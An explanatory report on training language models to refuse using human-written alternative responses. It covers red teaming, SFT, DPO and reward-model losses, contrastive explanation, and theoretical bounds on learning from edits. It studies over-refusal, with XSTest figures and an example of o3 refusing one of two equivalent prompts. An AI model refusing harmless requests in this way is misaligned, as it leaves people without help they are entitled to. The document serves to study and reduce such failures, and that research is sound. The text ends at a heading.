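# Training AI models to refuse safely with human-written alternative responses

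## What a human-written alternative response is and how a model is trained on it

A human-written alternative response is a reply that a person writes to replace an answer that a language model should not have given. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then adjusts it in a second stage, called post-training, so that it answers questions usefully and declines certain requests. Alternative responses are used in post-training. They can replace either unsafe or needlessly evasive answers, and they respond to the same prompt (the user's message) as the original answer.

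Red teaming uncovers many unsafe answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two answers from the model and picked the more harmful one. These choices are preference comparisons, which judge text the model has already produced. A red teamer who writes an alternative response supplies new text, as annotators at Meta did for the model that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLAMA 2*.

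### Refusals and false refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks, though where refusal begins is partly a matter of convention. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for over-cautious models, sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the reply declines and then answers anyway. Under this scheme, a reply that only suggests doing something else is a full refusal, however friendly it is.

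False refusal, or over-refusal, is the opposite fault to harmful compliance. Touvron and colleagues define it as wrongly refusing a legitimate prompt because of an irrelevant safety concern, and they exclude cases where the model cannot do the task. One of their test prompts asks for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", where the user wants to stop a running program. It also explains that when developers strengthen safety training to make a model refuse more harmful prompts, the model tends to refuse more harmless look-alikes too. This matters for alternative responses because most of those written to replace unsafe answers are refusals, so they add refusals to the training data.

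Refusals also differ in what they contain. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) contrast the hard refusal, a single sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers something constructive instead. OpenAI, where they work, trained GPT-5 to prefer the second kind when it could not safely meet even part of a request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split a written refusal into a formulaic statement of non-compliance and a rationale. They divide rationales into generic ones, which describe "this kind of behavior" as illegal, and request-specific ones, which name the act, such as counterfeiting money.

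### One record, from prompt to alternative

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a message that will frighten an ex-partner into coming back. The model complies. It drafts a text which opens warmly, says how much the sender misses the ex-partner, and then hints that something bad may happen if they stay away. The red teamer writes this in its place:

> I won't write a message meant to frighten your ex. A threat would make them fear for their safety, and it could frighten the people close to them too. If you want to tell them you miss them, I can help you write something short and respectful that leaves the decision to them.

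The record now has three parts: the prompt $x$, the unsafe answer $y^-$ and the alternative $y^+$. In Kim and Kim's terms, the first sentence of the alternative is the statement and the second is a request-specific rationale. The third sentence offers help, which is the redirection that Yuan and colleagues recommend. A bare refusal would contain only the first sentence, or a stock phrase that fits any harmful prompt.

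The red teamer could instead have edited the model's draft, keeping the warm opening and deleting the threat. The edited text would be a harmless message to the ex-partner, so it would comply with part of the request, and the deleted words would show almost exactly where the fault lay. The fresh reply is addressed to the user, not the ex-partner. It also differs from the draft in tone, length and opening words, and a model could learn to use any of these differences to tell which answer was the good one.

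Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a person may improve an answer only partly, leaving the edited version far from the best one. Here, the edited message might still press an unwilling person to return. They study writing assistance, where users correct drafts for their own purposes, but the observation applies to text on any subject.

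### Supervised fine-tuning on the alternative

The simplest use of the record is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model assigns to a given target text. The target is the alternative response. If it consists of $T$ tokens $y^+_1, \dots, y^+_T$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^+_t \mid x,\, y^+_{<t}\right).$$

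Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the alternative, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is large where the model gives the red teamer's next token a low probability, and training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The prompt serves only as context. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that developers usually "mask" the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users will type.

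SFT trains the model on the red teamer's full wording, including the reason and the offer, but not on the unsafe answer. Raising the probability of the red teamer's response lowers the total probability of all other responses, but SFT doesn't specifically target the threatening draft. The formula also treats every token alike, including those in "I won't write" and "afraid for their safety", and no label marks the second phrase as the reason for the first. A model could therefore lower its loss on the opening words by learning to begin with "I won't" whenever a prompt contains "frighten" and "ex".

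### The alternative as the preferred half of a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a single record the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

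Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ is now the probability of the whole alternative, the product of its token probabilities. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this stage. Each fraction therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Meta set it to 0.1 for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

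Before the first update the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the alternative by 10 and lowers that of the threatening draft by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Each update pushes the alternative up and the threatening draft down, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the push depends on how wrongly the model currently ranks the two. Once the ranking is clearly right, the pair has little further effect. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the alternative becomes less probable.

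DPO thus uses the information that one answer was worse than the other, which SFT discards, but not the reason it was worse. The formula treats each answer as a whole, so the threat in the rejected draft, its affectionate opening and its letter form all become less likely together.

In the usual procedure, the model generates both answers in a pair. When a person writes the alternative, the model generates only the rejected answer, and Misra and colleagues note that this shift affects both the theory and the results in practice. The red teamer's phrasing may be text that the model would almost never produce. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for preference data from an outside source, which is to run SFT on the preferred responses first and use the resulting model as the reference. Here, the written alternative would be used first as an SFT target and then as the preferred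 answer in a pair.

### The record as data for a reward model

The record can also train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number for the quality of the response. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores. If $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$, then

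$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\right),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Afterwards the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers likelier, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

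This route discards the most text, because the language model trains only on scores for its own attempts and never on the red teamer's sentences. The scores are also relative. Lambert observes that adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, so the record shows only that the threat is worse than the alternative, not that it is unacceptable. But the language model can word a good refusal differently from the red teamer and still earn a high score. How well this works depends on what the reward model learned from the pair. It might give a high score to any answer that avoids threats, or to any answer that starts by declining.

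A developer can narrow that ambiguity by ranking more than two responses. Meta's annotators sometimes edited the better of two model answers, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a reward model trained on the resulting ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. In the running example, the developer could rank a bare refusal below the full alternative and above the threat. The top two responses would then both decline, and they would differ mainly in that the full alternative gives a reason and offers help.

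### A test with two sides

None of these losses distinguishes the reason for refusing from the rest of the response, so only the model's behavior on prompts outside the training data can show whether it learned the reason or just the wording that goes with refusals. A model that learned the point about threats should refuse the same harm in new words, such as a request to draft a note that lets a former girlfriend know what could happen to her cat if she does not move back in. It should also answer harmless requests that resemble the original, such as a request for a spooky message to frighten an ex-partner's guests at a Halloween party they are planning together, or a polite text asking the ex to return some books. A model that learned surface cues, such as the words "frighten" and "ex", should comply with some of the harmful requests, refuse some of the harmless ones, or both.

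Models need to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect record on the harmful ones, and a model that answers everything gets a perfect record on the harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to address this problem. It has 250 safe prompts that use alarming language and 200 unsafe prompts, which they made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". One version of the Mistral-7B model fully or partly refused only four of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also measures both over-refusal and harmful compliance, across several families of tests.

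Kim and Kim's experiment shows that testing a model only on harmful requests can miss a large difference in how often it answers safe ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. When each safety example contained a refusal statement and a rationale, the model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When the examples contained only the rationale, it still complied with 2% of the AdvBench requests but answered 71% of the safe prompts. Compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. Another language model had prepared the variants of the refusals, so the figures are more direct evidence about the structure of a refusal than about human authorship.

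XSTest is weaker at testing whether a model recognises reworded harmful requests, since its unsafe prompts share most of their vocabulary with the safe ones. A model that refused any prompt containing a word from a long list of alarming words, such as "kill", could still correctly refuse many of the unsafe prompts. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a failure that such a test can miss. They sent OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 provided figures for the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which began "Tell me how to light", in one sentence. The researchers attribute this to training that centres on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI had trained o3 on model-generated answers, so the example illustrates the failure but doesn't show how often human-written alternatives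 lead to it.

A pass on both sides shows that the model behaves correctly on those prompts, but it does not prove understanding, because a model relying on enough cues could give the same answers on any finite test. The model may also have learned about threats from its original training text rather than from the alternative response. To show that the red teamer's reason helped, researchers would have to compare the model with a copy trained on the same prompts with bare refusals, and find that the first model did better on requests new to both.

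## What theories of contrastive explanation say a pair of responses can convey

An alternative response can state the reason for a refusal to the model. A comparison between two items in the training data can also convey a reason, even if nobody writes it down. Philosophers explain how comparisons do this with a theory called contrastive explanation. It starts from the observation that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Different alternatives call for different answers, so the choice of comparison determines which reason is conveyed.

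### Fact, foil and the difference between them

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic (the thing to explain), a contrast class (the alternatives the questioner has in mind), and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason would count as an answer, such as a motive or a preceding event. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, in which case the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, the answer has to mention his motives.

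For van Fraassen, a good answer favors the topic, the outcome to be explained, over its rivals. In one of his numerical examples, ten possible outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090, but it lowers the probabilities of its nine closest rivals to almost zero. The answer is good because it makes the topic much more probable relative to its rivals.

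Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil, and later writers adopted these terms. His paper *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) gives a rule for answering contrastive questions, called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the history of the case where Q did not happen. Miller (2021) builds a formal model on this condition in *Contrastive explanation*.

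Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, applies the idea to the question of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a form of paralysis that can follow untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, his infection explains the difference, because it caused his paresis and Jones never had one. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones did not, so the questioner has to look for something else that only Smith had. The questioner can rule out everything the two men share, which Lipton points out includes similarities the questioner has not noticed.

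He also explains why a contrast can be more useful than a complete list of causes. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list would include many conditions that the engine needs to run, and removing one of them might stop the car from starting. If the owner asks why the car is smoking instead of running cleanly, the answer will probably identify the fault. Safety training carries a similar risk, because a model that avoids writing threats by refusing every message to an ex-partner also refuses to write apologies.

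### One prompt with two responses, or two prompts

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. It surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation to work out how an AI system should explain its decisions to people. His later paper distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. Counterfactual questions are about why a system gave one output rather than another for the same input. Bi-factual questions are about why it gave different outputs for two different inputs.

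Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures in images by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A user might ask why it labeled an image as a bee rather than a fly. The answer is that the image shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The program also used the number of legs, but bees and flies both have six, so the legs are not part of the answer. Each part of the answer pairs an actual value (four wings) with the value that would have led to the foil, "fly" (two wings). Anyone who knows how the program works can supply both values, but knowing only that the output was "bee" and not "fly" is enough to ask the question, not to answer it.

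A response pair leaves a model in much the same position. It has the form of a counterfactual question in which the prompt is fixed, the alternative response is the fact (what the assistant should have done), and the unsafe answer is the foil. Neither Lipton nor Miller proposed this application to refusals, which is an inference from the theory. It also uses their terms more broadly than they do, since they write about the causes of events, while the red teamer is concerned with what makes a refusal right.

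Suppose a user asks for a message that will frighten an ex-partner into coming back, and a person writes a refusal while a model writes a threatening draft. The histories of both responses include the same prompt, with the words "frighten" and "ex", and the same wish to intimidate someone. Under the difference condition, nothing in the prompt can therefore explain why one response is right and the other wrong. Read literally, the condition singles out the difference in who wrote them, which is not a reason to refuse any request.

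The unsafe answer is still a useful foil for the red teamer who writes the alternative. Miller observes that people who name a foil show which part of a system they do not understand. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends foils that represent the reasoning of the person who needs the explanation. In red teaming, the foil is the model's own answer, so the red teamer can see which mistake to address.

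A prompt pair has the form of a bi-factual question. Suppose a second user writes that an ex keeps sending messages that frighten them, and asks for help with a reply telling the ex to stop. The assistant should help with this one. Both prompts contain "frighten" and "ex", and both ask for a message to a former partner, so these features can't explain why the responses differ, just as the six legs couldn't in the earlier example. The prompts do differ in how the message would affect its reader.

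Lipton uses a similar case against Lewis's rival account. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis said he went to Monash University in Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. He counted the invitation as an explanation because it caused the trip he made and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that Monash's invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, but then it would not explain his choice. The word "frighten" in the harmful request is like Monash's invitation when Oxford has also sent one. It may have contributed to the refusal, but the harmless request contains it too.

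### Two rules and three kinds of evidence

A small calculation shows how much each kind of record could tell an ideal learner. Suppose the learner is trying to work out which of two rules the red teamer follows:

- The word rule: refuse when the words "frighten" and "ex" appear.
- The intimidation rule: refuse when the message would intimidate someone.

The learner starts with no preference, so the odds are 1:1. Suppose also that the red teamer applies the rule correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, each new piece of evidence $E$ multiplies the odds by a ratio:

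$$\frac{P(\text{intimidation} \mid E)}{P(\text{word} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{intimidation})}{P(\text{word})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{intimidation})}{P(E \mid \text{word})}.$$

The ratio on the far right compares how probable the evidence is under each rule. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the learner has learned nothing about which rule is right. The table shows the odds as the evidence comes in.

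| New evidence | Probability under the intimidation rule | Probability under the word rule | Odds for the intimidation rule | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Response pair: the red teamer prefers refusing the threat request | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Prompt pair: the red teamer also helps the frightened user | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19:1 | 0.95 |
| Stated reason: the alternative mentions fear for one's safety | 0.80 | 0.10 | 152:1 | 0.99 |

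The response pair doesn't change the odds, because both rules call for a refusal. Even a thousand response pairs would leave the odds at 1:1 if they were all for threatening requests that contain the two words. The prompt pair changes the odds because the rules call for different responses to the frightened user. The size of the change depends on the red teamer's reliability. At 80% accuracy, the ratio would be 4 instead of 19.

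The figures for the stated reason are guesses. They assume that a red teamer who cares about intimidation would usually mention the fear a threat causes, and that one who was checking for words seldom would. Without the prompt pair, a mention of that fear would raise the probability of the intimidation rule from 0.50 to 0.89. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" would leave it at 0.50, because it is equally likely under both rules. A generic rationale, in Kim and Kim's sense, would barely raise it.

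Prompt pairs and stated reasons also have different limits. A prompt pair can only distinguish between rules that give different answers on those two prompts. The pair in the example gives no direct guidance on a note telling a former girlfriend what could happen to her cat, because the note contains neither of the two words, though a reason that mentions fear would be relevant to it. However, a reason covers only what its author thought to write down, while a prompt pair controls for every feature the two prompts share, including those its author overlooked.

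Response pairs can separate some rules, but only rules about responses. Suppose two such rules, "good answers open by declining" and "good answers contain no threat", start at even odds. If the red teamer writes a fresh refusal, it is better than the threatening draft under both rules, so the odds stay at 1:1. If the red teamer instead edits the draft, keeping the warm opening and deleting the threat, neither version opens by declining. The declining rule does not distinguish between the two versions, so the chance of preferring the edited one is 0.5 under that rule and 0.95 under the no-threat rule. The odds move to 1.9:1 in favor of the no-threat rule, a probability of about 0.66. An edit can therefore be more informative than a fresh refusal about what was wrong with the answer, although it still does not show which requests the model should refuse.

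### Near misses

The two-rule calculation overstates the value of prompt pairs, because real prompts differ in more than one way. Only the frightened user asked for a "reply", so a learner could adopt an exception rule of refusing when "frighten" and "ex" appear unless "reply" also appears. If all three rules start with equal probability, the prompt pair reduces the word rule to less than 3% but leaves the intimidation rule and the exception rule at about 49% each.

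Lipton acknowledges that there is seldom only one causal difference between fact and foil, and he leaves open how an explanation should deal with several. An obituary, *In Memoriam Peter Lipton*, notes that he did not think a contrastive question could by itself pinpoint the relevant cause.

The usual remedy in science is to find or create a closer comparison. *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a course handout on Lipton's book of that name, describes how the physician Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever in two maternity wards. He noticed that medical students came to the affected ward after performing autopsies. The wards could have differed in other ways, so he had the doctors wash their hands before entering the affected ward. He then compared that ward before and after the change and found that the fever had declined.

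A red teamer can do something similar by adding a third prompt, "Write a reply that will frighten my ex", which the assistant should refuse. Under the exception rule, the assistant would help because the word "reply" appears, but under the other two rules it would refuse. After this record, the intimidation rule is at about 90%, and the word rule and the exception rule are at about 5% each. The new prompt is also a closer match for the frightened user's request, since both contain "reply", "frighten" and "ex" and they differ mainly in who would be frightening whom.

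*Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (Winston, 1970) described an early program that depended on examples of this kind to learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. To teach the concept of an arch, a teacher first showed the program two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The teacher then showed near misses, scenes that each failed to be an arch because of a single difference. In one, the uprights touched each other. The program compared the description of this scene with that of the arch, found the difference, and recorded that the uprights must not touch. In another, the top block lay on the ground, and the program recorded that the uprights must support it.

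The near miss had to be close because of the problem the exception rule illustrates. If the uprights had touched and the top block had also been on the ground, the program could not have determined which fault ruled the scene out. Genuine arches could vary much more. An arch with a wedge on top was still an arch, so the program learned that the shape of the top piece did not matter. If the concept is "requests to refuse", this suggests that a developer should vary the harmful prompts and keep each harmless prompt close to a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues did the latter when they built XSTest, although they were testing models, not training them.

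Winston's program received or built descriptions in terms such as "supports" and "touches", so a single difference between two scenes appeared as a single difference between their descriptions. A language model lacks this advantage because it has to form its own internal representation of a prompt. Two requests that differ by one word may differ in many respects inside the model, and the developer cannot choose which of those differences the model will use.

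### How much of this carries over to training

Philosophers disagree about how far explanation is contrastive. According to Miller's review, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions are about a plain fact and have no implicit foil. Someone who asks such a question wants to know the unbroken chain of causes that led to the fact. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" is only a way of asking why P happened and Q did not. Lipton replied that this makes the question too hard to answer. Miller defends Lipton's reply by pointing out that one can explain why the program said "bee" rather than "fly" knowing only that the image shows four wings, but a full explanation of "bee" would require all the other features as well. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, discusses a third position, that the whole dispute is about language and not about the nature of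 explanation.

This disagreement matters for what prompt pairs can achieve. A person might ask why threats are wrong without comparing them to anything. The answer would be that the message makes its reader afraid, the fear gives the sender power over the reader, and the reader returns without having freely chosen to. No prompt pair sets out those steps, but a written alternative can. The weakness of response pairs remains whichever side is right about explanation. If two rules call for the same response to a prompt, a preference for that response is equally probable under both rules, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

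Another difficulty is determining what counts as a reason. Van Fraassen lets the context of a question settle which reasons are relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that without further constraints this becomes an "anything goes" theory, in which any statement could pass as an explanation. Human readers of the ex-partner example supply a constraint by assuming that the reason for refusing must have something to do with harm, but the losses used in training don't include that constraint.

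Response pairs and prompt pairs may differ less than they seem to, though only a prompt pair shows how the request would have to change to become acceptable. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* distinguishes explanations that compare two outcomes from those that identify a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome, but it adds that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. Refusing and complying are two such outcomes, so asking why the assistant should refuse rather than comply is close to asking what change to the request would have made it acceptable. A learner given only a response pair would still have to get the changed request from elsewhere.

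The most serious limitation is that these theories are about people. Miller describes explanation as a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the listener believes. This can go wrong even between people. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) notes that the foil a listener has in mind may not be the one the explanation addresses. Training has no listener who asks a question and interprets the answer. The 8:1 ratio for the stated reason assumes a learner who treats the sentence about fear as evidence of the red teamer's rule, but SFT only makes that sentence more probable after the prompt. A model could learn to write that a threat would make someone fear for their safety whenever "frighten" and "ex" appear together, including in its reply to the frightened user. Finding out whether adding reasons helps in practice therefore requires experiments.

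The form of the losses creates a similar problem for prompt pairs. The DPO loss for one record contains a single prompt, so it never compares two prompts directly. If a developer adds the frightened user's request to the training data, it becomes a separate record with its own loss term, and the two records affect each other only because the same parameters have to fit both. A small model that could represent only the word rule and the intimidation rule could fit both records only with the intimidation rule. A large network could fit them in other ways, such as by memorizing the correct response to each prompt, so experiments that train on prompt pairs have to test for this with new prompts.

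A real model also does not start with odds of 1:1. If its architecture and earlier training make word cues much easier to learn, the odds for the intimidation rule might start at 1:9, and the prompt pair from the example would raise them only to 19:9, a probability of about 0.68. If the model already represents threats as a category, the odds might start at 9:1. The response pair would leave them unchanged, and the model could still refuse most reworded threats correctly because of its earlier training.

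## Mathematical results on learning from corrections and from comparisons

The two-rule calculation assumed that the red teamer's response was a good one. If a correction fixes only some of an answer's flaws, a model that copies it will copy the rest. Theorists have worked out how much a model can learn from such corrections. Most of their results are bounds, or limits on how far a trained model can fall short of the best one.

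### One edit, three signals

Misra and colleagues study an assistant that drafts text. A user sends a request $x$, the model replies with a draft $y$, and the user edits it into $y'$ or leaves it alone. The developer collects $n$ of these records, all with drafts from the same starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and can learn from them in three ways:

- Imitation uses the edited text as a target for SFT.
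- Preference learning treats the edit as evidence that $y'$ is better than $y$, and trains on the pair with DPO.
- Cost learning uses the size of the edit, since a worse draft should need more changes. The developer trains a second model to predict this size, then uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant write drafts that need little editing.

The proofs use a pessimistic version of cost learning. It assigns each draft the highest cost consistent with the data, so that the assistant can't exploit drafts whose cost nobody has measured. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this maximum is impractical to compute in general.

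All three methods aim at the same ideal model:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the average size of the edit that users would make to draft $y$, and $\beta$ controls how close the ideal model must stay to the starting model. By this definition, a good answer is one that users would change little.

The theory also needs an assumption about editors. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. The balance assumption is that

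$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

If the ideal model gives one answer nine times as often as another, editors must turn the worse answer into the better one nine times as often as the reverse. They can make mistakes, but bad ones must be rare. Whatever the draft, editors must also write the single best answer with at least some probability $\gamma$, which can be small and can vary between prompts.

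Balance implies that the pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO assumes. This justifies using DPO even though the language model generated only one answer in each pair.

### When editors go only part of the way

An example with invented numbers shows how imitation and preference learning come apart. Suppose there are three possible responses to the request for a message that will frighten an ex-partner: the threat, a softened message that still presses the ex to return, and the full alternative. The starting model gives them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Editors usually stop at the softened message:

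| Model's answer | Edited version is a threat | Edited version is a softened message | Edited version is a full alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Softened message | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| Full alternative | 0.2% | 2% | 97.8% |

These figures satisfy the balance assumption for an ideal model that gives the three responses 1%, 9% and 90% of the time. For instance, editors turn threats into softened messages nine times as often as the reverse (72% against 8%), and the ideal model gives the softened message nine times as often as the threat.

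With unlimited data, imitation reproduces the same mix of responses that editors submit. Full alternatives make up about 22% of that mix ($0.80 \times 0.18 + 0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.978$), and most of the rest are softened messages.

Preference learning uses the direction of the edits instead. Edits from a threat to a softened message make up 57.6% of all records ($0.80 \times 0.72$), and edits from a softened message to a threat make up 1.2% ($0.15 \times 0.08$), a ratio of 48 to 1. The same calculation gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for the full alternative over the softened message. If the constant in the DPO loss is 1, as in the proofs, DPO multiplies the starting odds by these ratios, so 80 : 15 : 5 becomes 80 : 720 : 7,200, which are exactly the ideal model's odds.

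| | Threat | Softened message | Full alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After imitation | 9% | 69% | 22% |
| After preference learning | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Imitation can catch up if the developer repeats it, each time collecting new edits of the retrained model's answers. The share of full alternatives would rise to 37% after a second round and 49% after a third. Misra and colleagues prove that repeated imitation approaches the ideal model, but the editors must do new work in each round.

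The example relies on some editors writing the full alternative. If none did and the model never produced it either, no pair would contain it, and the DPO loss would not determine its probability. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings barely changed the average.

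The model had gone far beyond both responses in the direction of the difference between them. This can be useful, as in another experiment where Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses from weaker models. SFT on the better responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. But in the headings experiment, moving further in the same direction stopped being an improvement. If alternatives differ from unsafe answers most consistently in that they decline, a similar overshoot could produce false refusals.

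### The bound for imitation

Misra and colleagues' bound for imitation generalizes the example. If the number of records is at least proportional to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model's shortfall satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\text{SUP}}) \le \varepsilon + O\left(\min\left\{\eta_{\max}\, D,\; \bar\eta_{\max}\sqrt{D}\right\}\right).$$

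$|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose among, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from limited data. $D$ is the average distance between the starting model and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\eta_{\max}$ is $1-\gamma$ for the prompt on which editors are least likely to write the best answer, and $\bar\eta_{\max}$ is a root-mean-square version over all prompts. The second option in the brackets can be smaller than the first when editors do badly on only a few prompts.

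In words, the shortfall is at most a sampling error plus a term that grows with the starting model's distance from the ideal and with the editors' failure to write the best answer. More data shrinks only the sampling error. The other term remains because editors start from the model's own draft. If the draft is poor and the editor only improves it somewhat, the target is still poor, and collecting more such targets doesn't fix this. In the example, the starting model's distance from the ideal is 0.85. The theory guarantees that one round of edits reduces this to at most $(1 - 0.18) \times 0.85 \approx 0.70$, and the actual figure is 0.68.

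Red teamers look for prompts on which the model fails, so the starting model is likely to be far from the ideal on those prompts, which makes the bound less favorable. But a red teamer who ignores the draft and writes an excellent reply from scratch has a $\gamma$ close to 1, which makes the second term nearly vanish. Imitation is then a sound method. The bound depends on how often people write the best response, not on how much they write.

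### The bounds for preference and cost learning

For preference learning, $\gamma$ does not appear. Up to constants, the number of records that guarantees a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$n \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{PREF}}^2}{s^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the logistic function at the most extreme score differences. (Misra and colleagues' main text has $C_{\text{PREF}}$ without the square, but the proof in their appendix gives the square.) $C_{\text{PREF}}$ measures coverage. It is large if a model can look accurate on the answers in the data and still be badly wrong about the answers it would give itself. Editors can therefore be timid, provided that they satisfy the balance assumption and that their pairs cover the relevant responses.

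Cost learning doesn't need the balance assumption. Its bound is

$$n \gtrsim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + \bar C_\star^2\, d\, \log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate cost functions, $d$ measures their complexity, and $\bar C_\star^2$ is the average of $(\pi_\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the starting model's answers. In the example $\bar C_\star^2$ is about 16. If the starting model gave the full alternative once in 2,000 answers instead of once in 20, it would exceed 1,600. Cost learning therefore suits a model that already gives good answers fairly often, which is seldom true of a prompt that has just defeated it.

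### Experiments on summaries and emails

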